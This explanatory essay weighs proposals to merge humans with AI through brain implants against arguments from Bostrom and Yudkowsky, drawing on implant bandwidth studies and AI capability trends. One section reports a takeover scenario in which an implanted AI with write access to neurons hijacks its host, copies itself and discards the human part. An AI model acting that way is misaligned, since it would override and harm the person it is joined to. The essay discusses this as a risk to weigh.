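# Why Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark doubt that merging with AI solves alignment

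## The proposal to stay safe by merging with AI

Merging with AI is a proposal for keeping people safe once machines become much more intelligent than humans. Its advocates, several of whom run technology companies, want humans to join their minds to AI systems, most often through brain implants, so that no superior machine intelligence ever exists separately from humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, three of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, have each made different arguments that count against the plan.

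The danger comes from superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, so a great deal would depend on what those goals were. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or humanity would want it to pursue, and researchers' methods are imperfect even on today's systems. Most of that work treats the AI as a separate entity whose goals must be the right ones. A merger is any arrangement in which a human mind and an AI become parts of one thinking system. It seems to avoid the problem because, if the AI is part of you, there is no second party whose goals could conflict with yours.

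The usual tool is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals to it, or both.

### Three kinds of merger

People use the word "merge" for at least three quite different arrangements.

The most modest version of the proposal is a faster link to an AI that stays outside the head. The AI runs on ordinary computers, as chatbots do now, and the person directs it by thinking instead of typing. Naomi Bashkansky (2026) describes such a link in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky imagines a researcher in 2027 who puts on a headband one morning and glances over some plots. Software detects the researcher's confusion about the labels, turns it into a written request, and sends the request to an AI agent,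 which passes it to a subordinate agent. This happens about every ten seconds, with no deliberate inner speech. Bashkansky forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take in the encoded thoughts directly. Even then, the person and the AI are separate systems, and the person can take the headband off.

In a deeper merger, AI parts would take over some of the brain's work. An implant might store and retrieve memories, for example, or do some of the planning. Some of the person's thinking would then happen in the implant, so switching it off would remove part of what they think with. This would make the person a cyborg in a stronger sense than wearing a headband would.

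Uploading would replace the biological brain with software. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model of it and run the model on a computer as an upload, also called a whole brain emulation. An upload could in principle run faster, keep backup copies and connect to an AI without surgery. Some advocates therefore see uploading as the final stage of merging with AI, although an upload has not yet merged with anything.

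Human intelligence enhancement, for example by genetic means, is a separate idea. It would make people smarter without joining them to a machine.

### The case that Musk, Altman and Buterin make

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, told a television interviewer in 2018 that humans must merge with machines to overcome the existential threat of AI, in remarks collected in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He argues that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into small corners of the Earth, and that the remaining gorillas and chimpanzees live in zoos or in patches of jungle that amount to big cages. Musk expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin, and he thinks humans could end up like the gorillas.

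Musk told Axios that Neuralink's long-term aspiration was a symbiosis with AI. He also had a political reason, which was to keep governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on intelligence in purely digital form. The implant was therefore meant to protect its users from both the AI and its owners.

Musk thinks people are already part of the way to merging with AI, because their phones, computers and watches form a "digital tertiary layer" on their cognition. The first two layers, in his account, are the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. He hopes for an AI layer that people experience as part of themselves, as they do their cortex, and that they communicate with through electrodes instead of by using their thumbs on a screen.

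A year earlier, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Merge* that humans had already begun to merge with machines and would continue to do so gradually. In his account, phones directed what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found the algorithms very hard to resist. But he doubted that anyone could stop the process. Unless humanity destroyed itself first, he wrote, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to arrive.

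Altman wanted a merge to avoid conflict. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, because only one can be. A merge removes the rivalry by putting everyone on one team, whose members care about each other's well-being, and Altman called it "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he described, humanity acts as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and is then no longer needed.) His version of a merge does not strictly need a brain-computer interface. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or it could mean that everyone becomes really close friends with a chatbot.

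Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, arrived at merging in a late-2023 essay by ruling out two other ways to handle superintelligence. The first was to let a single trusted body build it. Buterin doubted that people would trust any such body, because in nine informal polls he ran across three online platforms, most respondents each time preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. The second was to have many competing AIs, with none dominant. He had found that keeping power spread out in Ethereum took constant deliberate effort, and he expected it to be harder with AI, because a system that improves itself can pull away from its rivals. In a 2024 interview about the essay with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if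 growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening. He also thought that even a stable balance among superintelligences would leave humans as their pets.

Some people might settle for that, but Buterin replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that many plainly would not. He pointed to people who make enough money to retire in comfort and keep working anyway.

That leaves the option of making humans part of the superintelligence. Buterin argued that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to find and stop every small group with a few processors. In his view, humans using tools by hand could not compete with such an AI, so people and computers have to cooperate more closely. His path starts with ordinary tools such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns on a draft.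 Brain-computer interfaces come next, and he expected them to shorten the feedback loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain come later, and eventually uploading.

Buterin also argued that this path is better for alignment because people who give feedback at each step of a decision have less incentive to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI has less chance to do something on its own that goes against human values. He acknowledged that the steps may be irreversible and may give powerful people a further advantage, and that the devices would read and write people's minds. He wanted a security-focused open-source movement to take the lead, rather than companies with proprietary products.

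The idea has spread well beyond these three. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that quotes Altman, the writer finds it hard to imagine humans keeping their collective grasp on the world without several technological breakthroughs, including a faster fusion of people and machines.

### The argument as three premises

None of these advocates sets the case out formally. Put in order, it needs three premises:

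1. A good enough link between brain and machine lets humans keep pace with AI.
2. The AI part will serve the person's will, because it is part of the person.
3. All this can be ready in time, meaning before someone builds a superintelligence that stands apart from people.

If all three premises hold, people who merge with AI can still compete and keep control of their own half of the merged system. The argument needs all three, because a person who cannot keep pace with the AI has no control over the merged system, and a merger that comes after an independent superintelligence is too late to prevent one.

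Buterin relies most on the premise about keeping pace. He contrasts using a computer by hand with a connection that responds in milliseconds, and he treats the slowness of working by hand as a large part of what holds humans back. Engineers would describe this limit in terms of bandwidth, the number of bits a channel carries per second.

Only the premise about the person's will addresses alignment; the other two concern speed and dates. Musk's idea of a tertiary layer expresses this premise, and so does Bashkansky's expectation that AIs will stop being coworkers that people struggle to keep up with and become "a natural, joyful extension of you". The reasoning is roughly that an AI that was as much a part of someone as their arm would, like the arm, have no agenda of its own. Buterin instead supports the premise by relying on human feedback at every step, which depends on how people design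 the system and would apply to an AI on a desk as well as to one implanted in the brain.

Advocates have offered rough guesses about when merging will happen. Musk told Axios that the implant technology was "probably on the order of a decade" away, which points to about 2028. Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075, and added that it would probably happen sooner than most people thought. But the proposal depends on merging before superintelligence arrives, so these dates are only useful when compared with estimates for superintelligence, and AI has advanced quickly since both men gave theirs.

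### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

So far, Neuralink has built a link that carries signals out of the brain, for patients who cannot use their hands. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine cover story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, follows the first of these patients, Noland Arbaugh. An accident at a lake in 2016 left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, and for years he controlled a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The implant, about the size of a quarter, picks up the electrical activity of nearby neurons and sends it wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go, which lets him send messages, browse the web, and play chess and video games.

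Vance writes of AI fused right into Arbaugh's brain, which describes the ambition more accurately than the device. Software on the computer's side works out which movement the user intends and turns it into a command, but no part of the machine does any of the user's thinking.

In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results can support a request to sell a device. More than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then. Hollie Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible for the trial. The approval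 covers only the trial, and the implant remains investigational. It does not cure ALS or paralysis, and Silverman notes that it does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

Merge Labs is much younger and states the larger goal more openly. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published in January, gives the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and lists Altman among the co-founders, in a personal capacity. OpenAI invested in the first funding round and promised to collaborate on AI models for the research. It expects AI within the interface to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals. Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and TechCrunch at $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

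Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead of pushing electrodes into brain tissue, as its founders explained in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Current implants reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons close to them. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres and still resolve detail down to about a tenth of a millimetre. It detects the firing of neurons much less clearly than an electrode does, so the company wants to add proteins to the neurons to make their activity easier to detect. The founders would not say how they would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

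Merge Labs plans to start with medical trials and hopes to make a device for the general public after that. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that the work would probably take many years. He also said he had come to see such a device as just as important as artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it would make the technology meaningful to people.

Medical uses were always part of Musk's pitch, and in 2018 he mentioned spinal cord injuries and memory loss alongside symbiosis. By October 2026, medical uses had become his main public emphasis. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes his plans for two implants, Telepathy for paralysis and Blindsight for blindness, and his hope that later technology will let people walk and use their hands again.

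Musk's view of the long run has changed more. For years he had used the phrase "biological bootloader" to warn about what humanity might turn out to be. On 5 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* reported that he had recast the phrase to suggest that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He remained concerned about AI safety, and someone could hold this view and still want to merge. But Altman used the same phrase in 2017 for the future he hoped a successful merge would avoid.

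## Bostrom: why brain implants are an unlikely route to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares five possible routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He concludes in chapter 2 that interfaces are an unlikely source. He does not discuss there the separate question of whether an implant would keep anyone safe from a superintelligence. niplav points this out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, because a critic had cited the chapter against Neuralink's safety plan. Still, if Bostrom is right, there is reason to doubt the premise that a good enough link lets humans keep pace with AI.

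### The argument of chapter 2

Bostrom's first objection is the medical risk. Electrodes implanted in the brain can cause infection and bleeding, shift out of place, and impair thinking. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large improvement in return.

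Technical progress could weaken this step more than any other. Merge Labs hopes to replace electrodes with ultrasound, and Bashkansky's headband needs no surgery. But implants still move, and in the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation some of the threads pulled back out of his brain. His daily best cursor performance rose to 8 bits per second, fell to 2 and then recovered to about 8 (Neuralink, 2024). The rest of Bostrom's argument would hold even if the operation were harmless.

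Next, he argues that enhancement is much harder than therapy. A therapeutic implant can replace a severed nerve or a damaged cochlea while the healthy parts of the brain work as before. An implant for a healthy person has to add a substantial amount of intelligence that the person could not get more easily in another way. Bostrom thinks healthy people could get most of the benefits by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body, at far less risk and expense. He writes that "we do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about screens.

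The eye is also very hard to beat as an input device. Bostrom puts the retina's output at nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex, a large amount of brain tissue, specialises in extracting meaning from it. A faster input would do little for how quickly a person thinks or learns unless the machinery that makes sense of the data improved to match, and that machinery is almost the whole brain. People would therefore need a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom says is another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one could house it outside the skull, so they would have no reason to operate on a person.

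He also considers sending thoughts or expertise directly from one brain to another. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, and the meaning of any one concept is probably spread across a great many neurons. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, this is why he thinks such "downloading" is infeasible. People get round the problem by putting their thoughts into a shared language. A device that skipped language would have to translate one brain's activity into equivalent activity in another, in real time. Bostrom suspects that building this translator is as hard as building a general AI, and that anyone who understood brains well enough to do it could build an AI modelled on the brain instead.

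An adult's brain might learn to interpret the signals from a permanent implant, as an infant's learns to interpret signals from the eyes, so the implant would not have to translate them. Bostrom grants that this could work, but asks why one would not show the same information to the retina as a pattern, or play it to the ear as sound, and let the brain learn from that. He also cites experiments in which a prosthesis in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, improved performance on a simple memory task. He therefore does not seem to rule out all enhancement by implants, though this improvement is far from superintelligence.

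### Ten bits per second

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that thinking is the bottleneck. He had good reasons for this claim but no overall measurement to support it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, have since estimated that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second.

They count the possible actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

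Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that the fingers are not the main cause of this. A competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which is 11.8 bits per second with hardly any use of the hands. If the hands were the main limit, looking should have been much quicker than solving, but solving took only slightly longer.

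The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The activities in their survey range from about 5, for memorising binary digits, to 50, for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. But even a reader who takes in 45 bits per second uses less than one part in 200,000 of what Bostrom says the retina can carry, which supports his argument that people don't lack input capacity.

Faster input would save little time on work that is mostly thinking. Suppose an engineer spends an hour on a problem, 10 minutes reading and 50 minutes thinking. If an implant delivered the reading material ten times faster, and the engineer could somehow absorb it at that rate, reading would take 1 minute and the whole task 51, making the engineer about 1.18 times as fast. If input takes a share *s* of the time, a tenfold speedup leaves (1 − *s*) + *s*/10 of the original time, so someone who reads for half the hour would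 finish in 33 minutes, which is a real gain. Even instant input would leave the first engineer at 50 minutes, while an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, the kind Buterin worries about, would do the hour's work in 3.6 seconds. The example also overstates the implant's benefit, because most of the time spent reading goes on understanding the words.

### What implants managed in 2025 and 2026

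Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Recent results allow a partial check of this prediction. Under their assumptions, dividing a text rate in words per minute by twelve gives bits per second.

The best long-term record comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. A man with ALS used their speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute, a little under 5 bits per second, and in tests he moved a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. The software got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt, so the rate of correct information was somewhat lower than the word count suggests. (The accuracy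 of more than 99 per cent that the team also reports comes from tests in which he repeated sentences off a screen, at about 31 words per minute.)

Neuralink's numbers are higher and less well documented. On 28 October 2026 the company announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in the first week with a speech implant, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. That is about 6 bits per second. 江流川 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that no full paper has appeared and that 75 could be a peak or an average.

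Cursor control through implants has advanced further. An able-bodied person moves a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Neuralink says several participants have exceeded that range, one within a week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) describes a paralysed participant who drove a car remotely through an implant. In laboratory tests, this person reacted at least as fast and as precisely as able-bodied people using a mouse.

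So the best implants are now roughly as fast as a hand on a mouse, and none is much faster. Zheng and Meister would expect this, but it supports their view less than it seems to, because these devices read the brain's attempts to move or speak and so may be limited to the speed of moving and speaking. A device that read some other kind of brain activity might be faster.

Paradromics, a company that makes implants, disputes the 10-bit figure. It counts 14 major groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled ten times a second, and arrives at about 465 bits per second for bodily movement alone. The arithmetic is correct, but Paradromics treats every joint as an independent choice among equally likely positions. When someone plays the piano or rides a bicycle, most of those positions follow from one another or make no difference to the task, and Zheng and Meister leave such variation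 out on purpose. The company also reports more than 200 bits per second on its own benchmark, but that measures how much information the device collects, not how much a person could deliberately say through it.

### The case for faster output

Bostrom's point about the retina concerns information going into the brain, whereas Musk mostly complained that fingers are too slow at getting information out. On this view, Bostrom defended the brain's fast input but neglected its slow output, and a device that let people express their thoughts as fast as they have them would be very valuable.

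A faster interface would help if people had a fast stream of finished thoughts waiting to get out. Zheng and Meister call the belief that such a stream exists the "Musk illusion". They think people feel able to do any of a thousand things in the next second and mistake that for doing them all at once. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) is more cautious. He points out that all the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings may exist, and its size is an open empirical question. But he doubts that output could grow by orders of magnitude. A wide enough interface would pick up words that a person was considering, suppressing or merely reading, along with moods and half-prepared actions. A signal counts as something the person said only if they select and confirm it, and confirming takes time.

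Bashkansky's headband could be much faster than typing a request, but only because the person has stopped confirming each message. The more an AI acts on these unconfirmed signals, the more it has to guess what its user wants, as AI systems outside the head already do.

A more modest reply is that hybrids might matter for a while even if machines eventually outperform them. For some years a decent chess player with a laptop could beat both grandmasters and much larger computers. A person with an implant might similarly outperform both unaided people and early AI, and could use the advantage to do safety research. That is plausible, but the chess players used a keyboard and needed no implant. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion compared such teams with cavalry, in which horse and rider were formidable together without any physical connection between their nervous systems. The advantage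 is also temporary. niplav argues that once the AI passes human ability in the skills the task needs, the human becomes the bottleneck, and teams that drop the human can outcompete those that keep one.

### A thin link or a thick one

Bostrom's chapter is about capability, so the conclusion about alignment here is an inference from it. The inference is a dilemma about how much information the link between brain and computer carries.

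With a thin link, the person and the AI remain two systems, and the person can only supervise somewhat faster than at a desk. niplav describes this as a constant-factor advantage. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. The link also doesn't give people a new way of supervising, because they could use a keyboard to do almost anything they could do through an implant, such as rating an AI's plans or inspecting its internals. If none of those activities makes an AI safe at normal speed, doing them faster will not help much.

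A high-bandwidth link between brain and computer would let the computer do much of the thinking. By Bostrom's reasoning, the computer would then be a general AI, with whatever goals its training gave it. Implanting it would not change those goals, but it would give the AI direct access to the brain. niplav argues that an AI able to send signals to neurons could hijack the person and use them to spread copies of itself. People have some defences against manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it, but evolution has not prepared the brain for direct manipulation of its neurons.

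An AI whose goals conflicted with the person's would also have a reason to get rid of the human part, since that part could interfere with its plans. niplav therefore concludes that a merger helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser. niplav's analysis assumes that AI systems are maximisers, so someone who doubts this can reject the prediction about removing the human. The worry about write access would remain, because it requires only that the AI has some goal the person would object to. Calling the AI a third layer of the mind, as Musk does, does not remove the conflict. In niplav's view, the comparison with the limbic system fails because the limbic system is not a planner that is smarter than the cortex and has different aims from it.

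Two designs might avoid both problems. With a read-only link, the AI could not write to the brain, and niplav agrees that this avoids the takeover scenario. But such a link only speeds up output, and the evidence on output is not encouraging. The other design has humans do the long-term planning while the AI handles the short-term steps, which is close to what Buterin wants. niplav lists this as a possible use of interfaces because long-term planning may be where misaligned plans come from. But human planning would then slow down a system that has to compete with fully automated ones.

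The best way around this problem is probably to build the prosthesis as a copy of the person's own brain. niplav expects uploads to largely share human values, so an upgrade made this way might have roughly the right goals. Bostrom, however, predicted in his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, that cruder copies would come before faithful ones and yield "a distorted human-ish mind". He thought that even before the cruder copies worked, the research would probably lead to AI that borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular person.

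### Minds that outsource themselves

In a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom described what might go wrong even if all of this worked technically and people could hand parts of their thinking to machines that did exactly as asked.

The paper starts with uploads in a competitive economy. Researchers learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and to connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standard parts spread. An upload then has little reason to keep its own ability to do arithmetic when it can rent a better service, or its own language ability when a specialist will put its thoughts into words. Eventually it can hire a service to read its goals and make its decisions. Some uploads may prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they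 are less efficient and lose ground to those who outsource.

Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but the result could be an economy of specialised functions trading with one another, in which no collection of functions is unified enough to be conscious. Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where he imagined "a Disneyland without children", a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

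He offers this as a possibility, not a prediction. The most efficient arrangement might keep abilities together in bundles about the size of a human mind, and such bundles might well be conscious. Nobody knows which structures consciousness needs, a question that also troubles Tegmark. Bostrom worries that competition rewards efficiency whether or not anyone is there to experience the results.

Bostrom's scenario concerns uploads that outsource their mental functions, so applying it to implants is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is small for the deeper kind of merger, in which machine parts take over memory and planning piece by piece. At present, nobody can replace one person's planning with a standard part, because each human brain represents information in its own format. A successful merging technology would have to overcome this obstacle. The scenario also doesn't require misaligned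 AI. Every service can do what its customer asked and the customer can still disappear, so solving alignment in the usual sense would not rule it out.

Bostrom's remedy in 2004 was global coordination strong enough to change what competition rewards. This is hard to reconcile with Buterin's distrust of concentrated power.

### Smarter people, who still fall behind

Bostrom is open to improving human minds. In The Conversation, he called it "perhaps the most attractive path" to first raise humanity's biological intelligence, for example through genetic engineering, while also improving its institutions. In his book, he suggests that selecting among embryos over many rounds might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

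He denied that this would let people "keep up with the machines", because the physical limits on information processing are far higher for machines than for biological brains. Enhancement might even bring the machines sooner. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, shows biological enhancement contributing to progress on both AI and brain emulation. Bostrom still thought it better on balance for more competent people to manage the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. Enhanced humans could therefore be useful before superintelligence exists, but the merger proposal needs them to match it afterwards, which he thought they could not do.

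In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes up a different problem. He asks what would give a human life purpose if the transition to superintelligence went well and machines could do everything better than people. People in this future would be safe and conscious, but they might no longer feel that anything depends on their efforts.

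## Yudkowsky: why enhanced humans cannot keep pace with AI

Like Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks smarter people would be useful but still would not keep up with machines. He differs mainly in wanting the world to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) first. He thinks any plan that runs alongside that development will come too late.

### The cyborg horse

In 2025 Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The book's online supplement of questions and answers includes *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, and their answer begins with "No."

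They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Ford Model T went on sale. In principle, someone could put enough machinery into a horse to match the fastest racing car. But engineers would finish the racing car well before the horse, even if the horse project had a head start of two to twenty years.

Yudkowsky had already used a version of this comparison in March 2016, in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan titled *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that the first superhuman intelligences were unlikely to come from humans and machines "merging". It had taken a century after the first cars before anyone could even begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, he said, and a real car would still be faster. Horgan also asked if he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent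 cyborg. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of A and B both happening is never greater than the chance of A happening, so adding "cyborg" to "superintelligent" cannot make the forecast more likely. He also said he did not want to be a cyborg.

The analogy cannot prove that brains are like horses in the relevant way. People can delay AI, as horses could not delay cars, and a long enough delay would give the cyborg time to catch up. So the analogy mainly describes what happens if nobody delays AI. The online answer also gives more direct reasons.

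Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, point out that screens already deliver information to the brain well. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new material to the person's existing thoughts, skills and unspoken beliefs. Someone with a chess manual stored in an implant would still have to learn chess. Making that connection would require knowing what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "data format" of thought and experience, which they think scientists are still a long way from decoding.

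They also think output is hard to improve, because keyboards, mice and steering wheels already work well. They call implants like Neuralink's wonderful, though they do not name the company, and they want the work to continue. But they do not think it will lead to humans who can compete with even a relatively weak superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if the engineering succeeded, and a person could download experiences and run ten computers at once by thought, an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster while running a million computers. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom, expected enhancement to keep people level with artificial general intelligence for no more than a few weeks or months. AI research would keep improving the machine half of a cyborg while the brain half stayed much the same,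 until the cyborg was basically an AI system. He thought brain-computer interfaces could still help people make better decisions early on, such as how to align the first AGI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry in a footnote that if scientists did begin to decode the brain's formats, AI researchers might pick up useful ideas from the work before the biologists finished. A reply to *We have to upgrade*, the post that Shulman was answering, raises the same problem for uploading, since someone who understood the algorithms in one part of the cortex might build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could emulate a particular person. This is probably the weakest of the arguments today. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he did not expect neuroscience to supply the algorithms for the first strong AIs, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds, and AI has since advanced a long way without a decoded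 brain.

### "Growing Up is Hard"

Yudkowsky made an earlier argument that would apply even if there were no race. In his January 2009 essay "Growing Up is Hard", he argued that the parts of a brain evolved to work with one another as they are, so improving one part can damage the whole.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, caused by the loss of a small region of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. They often speak early and fluently, but they have trouble with simple problems about shapes and may never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky takes his explanation from *The Symbolic Species*, Terrence Deacon's book on the evolution of language and the brain. The rear of the cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal cortex is about normal. Signals from the frontal cortex, including some of the social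 emotions, therefore prevail more often than they should.

A frontal cortex that is too large only relative to other parts of the brain seems to change someone's personality as well as their abilities. Yudkowsky used this to argue against the idea that, since human evolution enlarged the frontal cortex, enlarging it further would make people smarter still. Brains have evolved through billions of trials, but only within a narrow range of conditions. He pointed out that a slight chemical imbalance in the brain can produce full psychosis. Someone might tolerate one upgrade, or two or three, but each takes the brain further outside the range in which its parts work together.

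He also worried about changes the person would not notice. As a modified brain's emotional balance changed, its goals might gradually shift. He thought upgrading humans by trial and error had some chance of success, but that in the worst case it might produce "insane gods". He described augmenting humans instead of building AI as "a desperate race against madness".

Readers objected that brains are more adaptable than this. People with severe brain damage can sometimes learn to compensate, and some of the limits on brain evolution have gone away. A baby's head no longer has to fit through the birth canal, and food is much less scarce. These are good reasons to think the brain could tolerate modest changes, but weaker reasons to think it could tolerate a merger, in which the machine half would have to keep growing to stay competitive.

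The essay does not discuss AI implants, so applying it to them is an inference. A headband that reads brain signals would hardly disturb the brain, but an implant that took over memory or planning would change what the rest of the brain receives, and software updates would keep changing it.

### Implant trials and AI time horizons

Recent measurements allow a rough test of the claim about pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours would complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

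*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Neuralink took 34 months to go from its first human implant, in January 2024, to approval for a pivotal trial. At the current rate METR measures, AI time horizons would double more than nine times in 34 months, roughly a 700-fold increase. Over the same period, the best cursor control through a Neuralink implant rose from about 8 bits per second to somewhere above 10. The units are not comparable, and a longer time horizon is not the same as greater intelligence, but AI is clearly improving much faster than the implants.

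Musk expected implants to improve about as fast as AI has. In August 2024, he predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they would reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and said that in five years "we might be at a megabit", or a million bits per second (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). To get there from 8 bits per second, the rate would have to double about every three and a half months. At that pace, implants would now carry around 1,500 bits per second.

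Genetic methods are slower still. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an analysis of how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the danger from AI, the most feasible way to raise intelligence by a large amount is probably reprogenetics, which means influencing the genes of future children. A child born in 2028 would start a research career around 2050. Yudkowsky wants to stop the race partly because the technology he prefers would do worse in it than the one he rejects.

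METR's trend is limited as evidence because most of its tasks have answers a computer can check, and models do less well on work that takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who expects judgement to stay difficult for AI for decades could reasonably think there is time to develop better implants.

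But AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to Newsroom America, an earlier, heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI can help design implants too, but doctors still have to wait to see how patients do. On present evidence, Yudkowsky is probably right that implants will not catch up unless somebody slows AI down.

### Stop first, then enhance

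Yudkowsky and Soares describe the alternative they want in another online answer, *Why would making humans smarter help?* AI companies would shut down frontier development, and biotechnology would then make some researchers modestly smarter, one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A large number of these people would have years or decades to work out how to align a superintelligence, and nobody would build one in the meantime.

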